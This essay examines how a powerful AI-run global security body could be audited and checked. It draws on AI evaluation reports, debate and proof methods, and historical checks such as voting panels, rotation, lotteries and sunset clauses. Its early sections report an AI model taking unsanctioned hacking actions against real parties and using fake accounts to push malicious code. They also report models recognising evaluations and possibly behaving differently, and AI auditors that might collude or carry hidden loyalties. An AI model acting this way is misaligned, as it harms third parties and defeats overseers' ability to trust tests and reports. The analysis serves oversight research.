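A public or governing board that could still refuse an AI system would need to know whether the system was safe. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the work of finding out into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents.

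In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, piloted an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October it reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

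METR's review judged Anthropic's argument and did not find a dangerous model. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's reassurance depended mainly on the models' limits, so it would apply poorly to an AI-run security body, which would need very capable AI.

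METR had far more access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

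Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. A financial auditor compares a company's books with agreed accounting rules, but researchers have no settled methods for assessing whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

Investigators have been more successful at finding out what a system did than why. In a 2026 AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

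Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Investigators therefore cannot simply accept a model's account of its motives. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test.

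Finding all the evidence can also be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems. The company used AI to gather the transcripts, and the collection omitted a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff found that set while collecting files to share with METR, so preparing for an outside audit helped before the audit began. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

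In December UK AISI reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

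The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test, or that it could tell tests from real work. The suspicion would hardly help it distinguish them if it also arose in 95 per cent of real tasks, but if it arose in only 5 per cent, the model could behave well in tests and badly at work. Either way, good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a model that suspected nothing.

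Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 and found signs inside the model, in 43 per cent of transcripts, that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. But the blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about how the model's behaviour changed. A board deciding whether to let an AI system command an armed unit would need this information.

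### Auditors from rival suppliers

People could not read 481 million transcripts, so AI will have to do much of the checking. UK AISI says it is already typical for one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may catch mistakes in the argument, but a model with a hidden flaw may not detect or report the same flaw in a closely related model.

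A security body could instead buy its auditing AI from a rival of the company that supplies its enforcement AI. Suppose each of two auditors misses 10 per cent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of violations get past both. If the second auditor misses half of what the first misses, 5 per cent get past both.

AI systems from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues also found problems like those of Mythos 5, though less pronounced, in other companies' models.

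A rival company auditing an AI system has a commercial reason to find faults, which resembles Madison's idea of ambition counteracting ambition, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them to win the contract. If two companies audit each other for several clients, both may prefer to keep quiet about faults, as the guards in Hurwicz's circle might. Either company could also have planted a secret loyalty in its product. A third AI could audit the auditor, and a fourth the third, but Strulovici's result suggests that a longer chain would not solve the problem.

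The governing board could test the auditors with planted violations, as in Rahman's model of the restaurant till. An auditing AI that recognised the planted cases could check those carefully and neglect the rest. If it only suspected that any case might be a test, it would have a reason to check them all. The board could make planted cases harder to recognise by inserting harmless violations into live work, such as a search of a cooperating laboratory without the required permit. People would have to choose these cases and keep them secret from both suppliers.

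### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

If two AI auditors disagree, the board has to decide which to believe, even when both know more than it does. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and each tries to convince a judge. The judge is a human or a weaker AI that might not be able to solve the problem alone.

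Debate could help because checking one step is easier than checking a whole argument. Suppose one system presents a calculation with a million steps and a wrong result. Its opponent asks for the result at the halfway point. If that result is wrong, the error is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. After about 20 questions like this, the judge has to check only one step.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent and that of AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tried a wider range of tasks. Debate helped weaker AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. The second situation is closer to judging an AI system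 that understands biology better than any inspector.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They considered a final AI rated 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91 per cent. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only about 10 per cent in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. Success fell further as the gap widened. These were simple games, so the percentages would not carry over to a real inspectorate, but they show that a longer chain of AI overseers may not compensate for a weak first one.

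Debate also needs evidence that the judge can trust. Two AI systems could argue skillfully about whether a laboratory is making a weapon, but if both rely on the same forged inspection record, both may fail to expose it.

### Proofs of limited properties

Some questions about software can be settled without trusting any AI. Programmers can write down a precise property, such as "this program never changes an old log entry", and then prove mathematically that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof. An untrusted AI can write the proof, because the checker rejects invalid ones. People then need to inspect only the checker and the statement being proved.

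In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required, provided that the hardware and a few other components worked correctly. The American military research agency DARPA later used seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave hackers control of the part of its computer that ran the camera. The hackers could not get from there to the flight controls.

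The imagined agency that closes dangerous laboratories could use a similar proof to show that its robots cannot fire unless officials from four countries have entered valid keys. That would be a strong guarantee, but someone could still deceive those officials about the target. "Attack only a genuine threat" is also much harder to specify precisely than "require four keys". Proofs are therefore most useful for the locks, logs and off switches around the AI.

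### Revealing a violation and little else

Guardians often have good reasons for secrecy, and AI companies have trade secrets to protect. In 2020, Andrew Trask and colleagues used the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people learn an agreed fact from sensitive information without seeing the rest.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way for an inspector to check whether a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspector shines neutrons through the warhead onto a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector. The host country secretly preloads that detector with a count of 700, so the final count is 1,000, and preloads every other detector to reach the same total. A genuine warhead therefore produces a blank image, while a fake produces a pattern.

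The host might preload the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one known to be genuine. A cheating host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping it in all five of five rounds. The inspector still needs a warhead that is certain to be genuine, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile.

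An AI-run inspectorate could apply the same idea to its records. Whenever the system made a log entry, the inspectorate would give member states a digital fingerprint of it so they could detect later changes. An audit program approved by all members would search the full log on a sealed computer and release only the entries that broke the rules. In a case like Iran's, the board would not need to see where the uranium was.

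Overseers would have to limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one record among a million. The fingerprints also cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the AI sent a robot into a laboratory and never recorded the visit, the audit program would find nothing wrong. The laboratory's own cameras and door records could expose the visit, so the inspectorate should let the places it inspects keep these records and submit them to the auditors.

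METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a simpler version of structured transparency. The public gets METR's conclusions and descriptions of the important evidence that Anthropic withheld. A second evaluator could examine the same confidential evidence and publish its own conclusions. Readers would then learn whether two informed groups agreed, without Anthropic having to reveal its secrets to competitors.

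## Checks on security powers and their record

Long before they had AI systems to audit, governments limited dangerous powers by splitting decisions among several people, moving officials from post to post, setting expiry dates on powers, and letting outsiders inspect the files. Each method has sometimes worked, but people have found ways to defeat them all.

### Divided authority

Suppose a global body may raid a suspected weapons laboratory only if a five-member panel approves. Each member has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and voting for an abusive raid that honest members would reject. Each also has a separate 10 per cent chance of being obstructive and voting against a raid that is urgently needed. If three votes are enough and the members go wrong independently, the chance of an abusive raid is

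10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The chance that at least three members block a necessary raid is also 0.9 per cent. Requiring unanimity cuts the chance of misuse to 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. But any one member can then stop the panel, so the chance of paralysis rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Enlarging the panel to nine members and requiring five votes works better, because it cuts both risks to about 0.09 per cent.

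All of this assumes that members become corrupt independently of each other. Suppose instead that three of the five come from allied governments and always become corrupt together.

| Votes needed | Misuse, all independent | Paralysis, all independent | Misuse, bloc of three | Paralysis, bloc of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% | 1.9% | 11% |
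| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.1% | 27% |

Under the three-vote rule, this panel is no safer than a single official. Requiring a fourth vote cuts misuse to a fifth of that level, because the bloc then needs support from someone outside it, and barely increases paralysis. The threshold should therefore be higher than the number of votes any one alliance is likely to control. But no threshold protects against an error that all the members make together. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one forged intelligence file deceives all five members, the chance of a wrongful raid is at least 5 per cent, even if the vote must be unanimous.

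The best voting threshold also depends on what a briber wants. A briber who wants a panel of five to act must bribe as many members as the threshold requires, but under a unanimity rule he can block action by bribing only one.

From the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy in Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments that wanted Poland to stay weak could pay one deputy to object, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one parliament passed any laws. Poland abolished the rule in 1791, and its neighbours finished dividing up the country four years later. The Security Council veto gives five governments a similar power to block decisions, and they can use it directly instead of bribing someone else to.

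Requiring several people to agree makes more sense when an act is irreversible. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to fire it but needed two other officers to agree. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, was on board only because he was the flotilla's chief of staff, and he talked the captain out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing, but a rule that let him decide alone would have been more dangerous.

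### Rotation and term limits

Tirole expected collusion to weaken when organisations moved supervisors around. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999; journal version 2004) tested this with students in Bonn. A student playing a firm could offer up to 9 talers, an invented currency, to a student playing an official. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the money, and there was a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

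The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36 talers, and a dishonest one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. If the firm paid a bribe of 6 and the official chose the dishonest decision, each of them finished the round with 48 talers after a small fee. Together they earned 24 more than under the honest decision without a bribe, while the other 16 people lost 48 in total.

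In pairs that stayed together for all thirty rounds, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers a round, and officials made the dishonest decision 43.3 per cent of the time. When the computer matched players at random every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and the rate of dishonest decisions to 14.3 per cent. Even officials who received an offer were less likely to do what the firm wanted, because they did not expect to meet that firm again.

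Later experiments mostly found similar results for officials but not for firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours to strangers less often.

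These players were anonymous and could not ask around. A real smuggler can find out from other smugglers which new customs officers take bribes, so rotation probably reduces bribery less in a port than in a laboratory. Smugglers have a large incentive to find out. U4, a research centre on corruption, cites estimates that some developing countries lose at least 30 per cent of their customs revenue to corruption.

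There is also a theoretical case for term limits. Marinovic and Szydlowski's *Monitoring with career concerns* models an offender who breaks the rules partly to discourage the monitor. Each unpunished offence is evidence that the monitor is bad at her job, which gives her less reason to keep up her skills. Term limits reduce the offender's temptation to do this, and in the model monitors who serve for a long time end up taking bribes to hide evidence.

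Whoever controls transfers can defeat the rotation of officials or profit from it by selling postings. In 1982 Robert Wade described how irrigation engineers in southern India paid for postings to the canals where they could collect the most money from farmers. Engineers who refused to collect it risked being transferred to a worse post. Setting transfers by a fixed schedule or a lottery would make it harder for a corrupt superior to sell them.

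Rotation also reduces expertise, an effect that Abbink's experiment left out. If a weapons inspector needs a year to learn the job, he spends a third of his service learning under a three-year limit and a seventh under a seven-year limit. The OPCW normally limits its professional staff to seven years, which seems a reasonable compromise. An inspectorate could move inspectors between countries much more often without dismissing them, though they would lose some local knowledge.

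### Choosing by lot

Choosing panel members by lottery makes it hard to know whom to bribe. Suppose 100 people are qualified to sit on a panel of five, and a government has bribed ten of them. If the government can influence appointments, it needs to get only three of them onto the panel for a majority. If the organisers draw the five by lot, the chance that at least three were bribed is about 0.7 per cent, and the government would have to bribe fifty people to get an even chance of a majority.

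Venice chose its head of state, the doge, by alternating lotteries and elections from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. Officials drew 30 members of the Great Council, an assembly of nobles, by lot, then drew nine of the 30. The nine elected 40 people, a lottery reduced the 40 to 12, and the 12 elected 25. Two more rounds of lottery and election produced 41 electors, who chose the doge with at least 25 votes. Because of the lotteries, a rich family could not tell in advance who the 41 would be.

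The lottery did not keep out ambitious men. Marino Faliero became doge in 1354 and within a year was plotting to make himself a prince. The Council of Ten, the republic's security committee, discovered the plot and had him beheaded.

The Ten were themselves dangerous. Venice created the committee in 1310 to deal with the remains of a conspiracy, supposedly for about two months. It kept extending the term and made the committee permanent in 1335, a medieval example of the ratchet. But members served for only a year and could not serve two years running, no family could hold two seats, and the three heads changed every month. The Ten still extended their authority into finance and foreign policy. In 1582 the Great Council curbed their power by refusing to elect the extra members who sat with them. It could do this only because the seats came up for election so often.

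No member of the Council of Ten made himself ruler of Venice. The rules were only part of the reason, since Venice also had no large standing army in the city for a plotter to use. The rules also protected nobles from one another more than they protected anyone else. Everyone in the lottery came from the same noble families, so it could not filter out views those families shared. A global body that drew its panels from retired officials of a few laboratories and ministries would have the same problem.

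### Two American sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act. Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for orders for any records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court normally meets in secret and hears only the government. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it nine times, once for only five weeks.

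Many members did not know what they were renewing. In 2006 the court had secretly accepted that the phone records of almost everyone in the country could count as relevant. The public learned of this in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the bulk collection made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

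Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when section 215 next came up for renewal. The section lapsed in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on terms. The renewal deadlines forced Congress to vote, but the votes did little to restrain the programme until members and the public learned from a leak what it was.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, gave the agencies a broader power. One court approval a year covers the surveillance of all foreign targets abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025. The agencies also collect the targets' messages to Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

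In 2024 Congress renewed the power for only two years and wrote the FBI's rules for approving searches into law. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. The need to win renewal probably encouraged some of this restraint. But we can't tell from the figures how much was due to that pressure and how much to the new rules, or whether the remaining searches were proper.

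In April 2026 the House rejected a five-year renewal of section 702 and then an 18-month one, and Congress passed an extension to the end of the month (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). The House passed a second extension, for 45 days, by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a third (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and section 702 expired the next day.

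Sledge (2026) writes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democrats had turned against renewing the powers after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. A sunset clause gives legislators who trusted one official with a power a chance to reconsider when they see who has it next, an advantage that the clause's supporters seldom mention.

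### Surveillance after the sunset

Collection under section 702 continued anyway. A transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The secret court had approved the latest yearly certifications on 17 March 2026, about a month before the original deadline, so collection can run until March 2027. The Brennan Center notes that Yahoo refused to comply with a similar order in 2008, after an earlier law lapsed, and that the court ruled against the company.

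A transition period is reasonable because cutting off section 702 information overnight could be dangerous. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, Michigan Public reports. But nine months is a long time for a power to continue after the law that created it has expired. Two senior senators also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would let the president replace part of a power Congress had allowed to expire.

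Supporters can also choose when to hold the vote. After the midterm elections of November 2026, a Republican senator described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to finish the renewal before the new Congress sat because he expected the new Congress to pass a very different version. Opponents wanted time to add a warrant requirement. By late November, Congress had not decided.

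A better sunset clause would make orders issued under a power expire soon after the power itself, perhaps within 60 days, and require a separate vote on each renewal. Before each vote, the agency would have to publish what it had used the power for, even if it had to leave out names and methods. Without that information, legislators might renew a power they would reject if they knew how it was used.

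### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring increasingly large legislative majorities to extend a state of emergency. A government could act alone for a week or two after an attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. Further extensions would require 60 per cent for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent from then on.

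In a legislature of 100, 41 members could block the first of these harder renewals, 31 the second and 21 the third. A president who renews whenever the blame he expects for an attack outweighs the political difficulty of renewing would find that difficulty growing each time. He would also have a reason to share information with his opponents, since he would soon need their votes. The House vote of 261 to 111 on section 702 was 70.2 per cent in favour, just enough for the 70 per cent stage and 37 votes short of the 80 per cent stage.

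South Africa's constitution has a mild version of this, requiring a simple majority for the first extension of an emergency and 60 per cent for later ones. France's experience suggests that even an 80 per cent threshold may not stop a renewal while people are frightened. France declared an emergency after gunmen killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. The following July, days after a massacre in Nice, the National Assembly voted 489 to 26 to extend it for the fourth time.

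A government can escape such a rule by moving emergency powers into ordinary law, where Ackerman's limits would not apply. France's parliament did this with versions of several emergency powers before the country ended its emergency in November 2017. A government can also declare a new emergency on the same subject and start again with a simple majority.

The other drawback, which resembles Poland's, is that a foreign power could end a justified emergency at the 80 per cent stage by bribing 21 of 100 legislators. Ackerman's scheme is therefore best suited to powers that mainly threaten the public, such as detention without trial. It would work poorly for renewing a team of inspectors, because the state they inspect would need to buy fewer votes as the threshold rose.

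### Overseers whom the overseen can dismiss

American inspectors general audit the agencies they work in and report to the head of the agency and to Congress. The president can dismiss them, but he must give Congress 30 days' notice and his detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without giving Congress either. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule makes a dismissal more embarrassing, so it deters only a president who wants to avoid the embarrassment.

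That month Trump also dismissed three Democratic members of the PCLOB, which Congress had created on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. On 21 January two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and he dismissed them along with the third. The board still existed and its powers were unchanged, but it had only one member left and needed three to take official action.

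Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board have six-year terms, but Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) notes that the law does not expressly stop the president from removing them earlier. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the president could not dismiss them without cause. Otherwise, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended his order, so the dismissals stood during the appeal. The court then paused the case pending the Supreme Court's decision in a similar one, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

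The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. It held, six to three, that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The majority reasoned that the commission uses executive power when it makes rules for private companies and takes them to court, and that anyone with such power must answer to an elected president. On the same day, the Court let members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

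The majority's argument about elections is serious, since an official whom nobody can remove is another unaccountable guardian. It applies less well to the PCLOB, which investigates and advises but cannot issue orders. LeBlanc and Felten could therefore argue that *Slaughter* doesn't cover them, but their position is still weak because the Court took a broad view of the president's power and the board's statute doesn't mention protection from dismissal.

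The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a larger majority, before a commission acts, though this might make the commission slower. Such rules restrain a commission that regulates companies, but they can weaken a body that oversees the government. The president disabled the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), for example, by leaving it with too few members for a quorum.

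Congress controls the Government Accountability Office more securely. The president cannot dismiss the office's head, who serves a single 15-year term. Few international overseers have that much protection. For example, the sanctions Ombudsperson and the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files depend on the governments they check.

### Courts, committees and leaks

Unlike an inspector general, a court can stop a security agency from acting, but a court that hears only one side depends on that side's honesty. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications in 2016 and 2017 to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The judges missed these because they saw only what the FBI gave them, while Horowitz could read the FBI's files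 and question its staff. He then checked 25 other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one, though the department later judged nearly all of them minor.

Legislative committees can read secret files and cut budgets, but secrecy rules can stop them from telling the public what they learn. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk but could not lawfully contradict him. The public found out three months later only because Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

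Security agencies may also spy on their overseers. While the Senate intelligence committee was investigating the CIA's torture of prisoners, CIA employees searched computer files that the committee's staff were using. The agency's director at first denied it. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general confirmed that five employees had gained improper access, and the director apologised. The committee published a long summary of its findings on torture that December. Without an inspector inside the CIA, the committee might have had a harder time proving its complaint about the search.

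Whistleblowers can bypass all of these channels, but they usually suffer for it, and they may reveal too much. Snowden exposed a programme that an appeals court later found unlawful. He also took documents about many foreign operations unrelated to Americans' privacy, and he has lived in Russia since 2013 to avoid prosecution. A legal way to report secret abuses to an outside body might have produced the same reform with less damage. It would have to protect contractors as well as employees and give them some reason to believe that the body would act.

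### When disclosure weakens a monitor

Marinovic and Szydlowski (2023), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, show how publishing everything to counter secrecy can make a monitor less diligent.

In their model, an auditor looks for cheating by a firm's managers and earns more if he has a good reputation. One type of auditor catches all cheating. The other, the strategic type, catches it only with probability a, which depends on how hard he works. Let x be a manager's estimate of the chance that his auditor is the first type. He then expects to get away with cheating with probability (1 − x)(1 − a). If he cheats by an amount m, he gains m when nobody catches him and always pays a cost of m²/2, so he chooses m to maximise

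(1 − x)(1 − a)m − m²/2,

which gives m = (1 − x)(1 − a). If he expects a strategic auditor to catch 40 per cent of cheating, he will choose m = 0.3 when x is 0.5, but only 0.06 when x is 0.9.

Cheating that an auditor misses sometimes causes a public scandal, which proves that he is not the reliable type. An auditor with a very good reputation has little reason to work, because managers hardly dare to cheat and a scandal is unlikely. One with a very bad reputation may not work either, since he has little reputation left to lose. Where reputation does motivate an auditor, it has the most effect when people are unsure whether he is reliable.

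If a regulator knows whether an auditor is strategic and announces it immediately, a strategic auditor has no reputation left to protect and stops working. Announcing it on a fixed date also fails. Marinovic and Szydlowski find that disclosure can help if it comes at random times, and that bad news is more useful when the auditor's reputation is low and good news when it is high. When the auditor's reputation is at its very highest, the regulator should disclose nothing.

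A director with something to hide could easily misuse this result. The model assumes an honest regulator who commits to a policy in advance, and the secret is the auditor's ability, not a crime. That ability is also fixed, which is partly why publicity destroys his motivation. A restaurant with a bad hygiene grade, by contrast, can clean its kitchen and earn a better one. Auditors who can lose their jobs or go to prison also have other reasons to work.

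The model supports surprise audits. Withholding a finding for a random number of months is awkward for a regulator, so Marinovic and Szydlowski suggest that regulators choose how to investigate and which evidence to collect. A global inspectorate could audit its teams at random times and publish any abuse promptly. It should be more careful about publishing a permanent ranking of its inspectors, because a cheating state could also learn from it which teams to fear.

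### Combining checks in a global body

Two panels can do better than one panel that must be unanimous. Suppose a raid needs three votes out of five on each of two panels, with the same 10 per cent risks as before. If failures are independent, the chance that both panels approve an abusive raid is 0.00856², or about 0.007 per cent, and the chance that at least one blocks a necessary raid is about 1.7 per cent. Requiring unanimity on a single panel of five would reduce the risk of abuse a little further but raise the chance of blocking a necessary raid to 41 per cent. To keep the panels independent, different groups of states should nominate the two pools of candidates, and a lottery should choose the members for each case.

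Inspections should be much easier to start than raids because they do less harm. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 states, vote to stop it within 12 hours. But no member demanded one for at least the convention's first 25 years, probably because governments feared a diplomatic quarrel or a demand in return. The inspectorate should therefore be able to start some inspections itself, including random ones that involve no accusation.

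Panel members and the chief auditor could serve a single term of about seven years, so that they never need support for reappointment. An independent tribunal should decide whether there is cause for dismissal before anyone is removed, since José Bustani won his case against the OPCW only after he had lost his job. If someone leaves early, a replacement should come automatically from a list drawn up in advance. A government could then not disable the auditors by dismissing enough of them, as Trump did with the PCLOB. The auditors also need a budget fixed for several years, because a large contributor that cannot close their office can still withhold money from it.

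Sunset clauses should apply to coercive powers but not to oversight. The power to raid laboratories should lapse if members do not agree to renew it, and any orders issued under it should end after a short transition. The auditors should continue their work unless a large majority votes to disband them. The Security Council has often done the opposite, imposing terrorism sanctions with no end date and creating expert panels that one veto can end.

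If the body has its own armed unit, member states could get some of the protection of counterbalancing by lending it troops from several countries.

Each check should also have its own source of information. Two panels that read the same forged satellite analysis would probably both approve the raid, even if a lottery had chosen their members. The second panel should receive evidence from the body's own inspectors or from a rival government, and hear someone argue for the laboratory. If the danger is too urgent for a full hearing, the panels could let the unit seal the building for 48 hours, which leaves time to discover a mistake before anyone destroys the laboratory.

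## Can a guardian be both checked and strong enough?

Every check on a global body lets somebody delay or stop it. A check that prevents a mistaken raid on a laboratory can also block a justified one. A guardian strong enough to stop anyone from causing a catastrophe, including a government that resisted, could also defeat a government that tried to disband it. But if member states keep enough force to overrule the guardian, one of them may have enough to defy it and keep building a weapon.

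### When a strong army stays loyal

Political scientists call the military version of this problem the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to defend a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. The usual conclusion is that a coup is most likely when a serious threat forces a ruler to build a large army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this overlooks the general's position after a coup, when he must defeat the same invaders or rebels himself.

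In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength S. Her own guards have strength 1 and the outside threat has strength T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so a coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1) and the army defeats the threat with probability S/(S + T). The general values ruling the country at 1, his present position at b, and death or prison at 0. Attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal when

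b × S/(S + T) ≥ S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c.

In McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present job is worth 0.25, and he loses 0.3 by attempting a coup. With an army of strength 4, a coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the threat has strength 1, he expects 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he rebels. If the threat has strength 4, he expects 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. The stronger threat reduces the value of ruling more than the value of his present job, while the loss from attempting a coup stays at 0.3.

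A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always avoid a coup. With the other values in the graphs, she would choose an army of strength 4 against the large threat, and it would be loyal. Against the small threat she would prefer an army of strength 3 but has to limit it to about 2.2 to keep it loyal, which lowers her chance of defeating the threat from 75 to 69 per cent.

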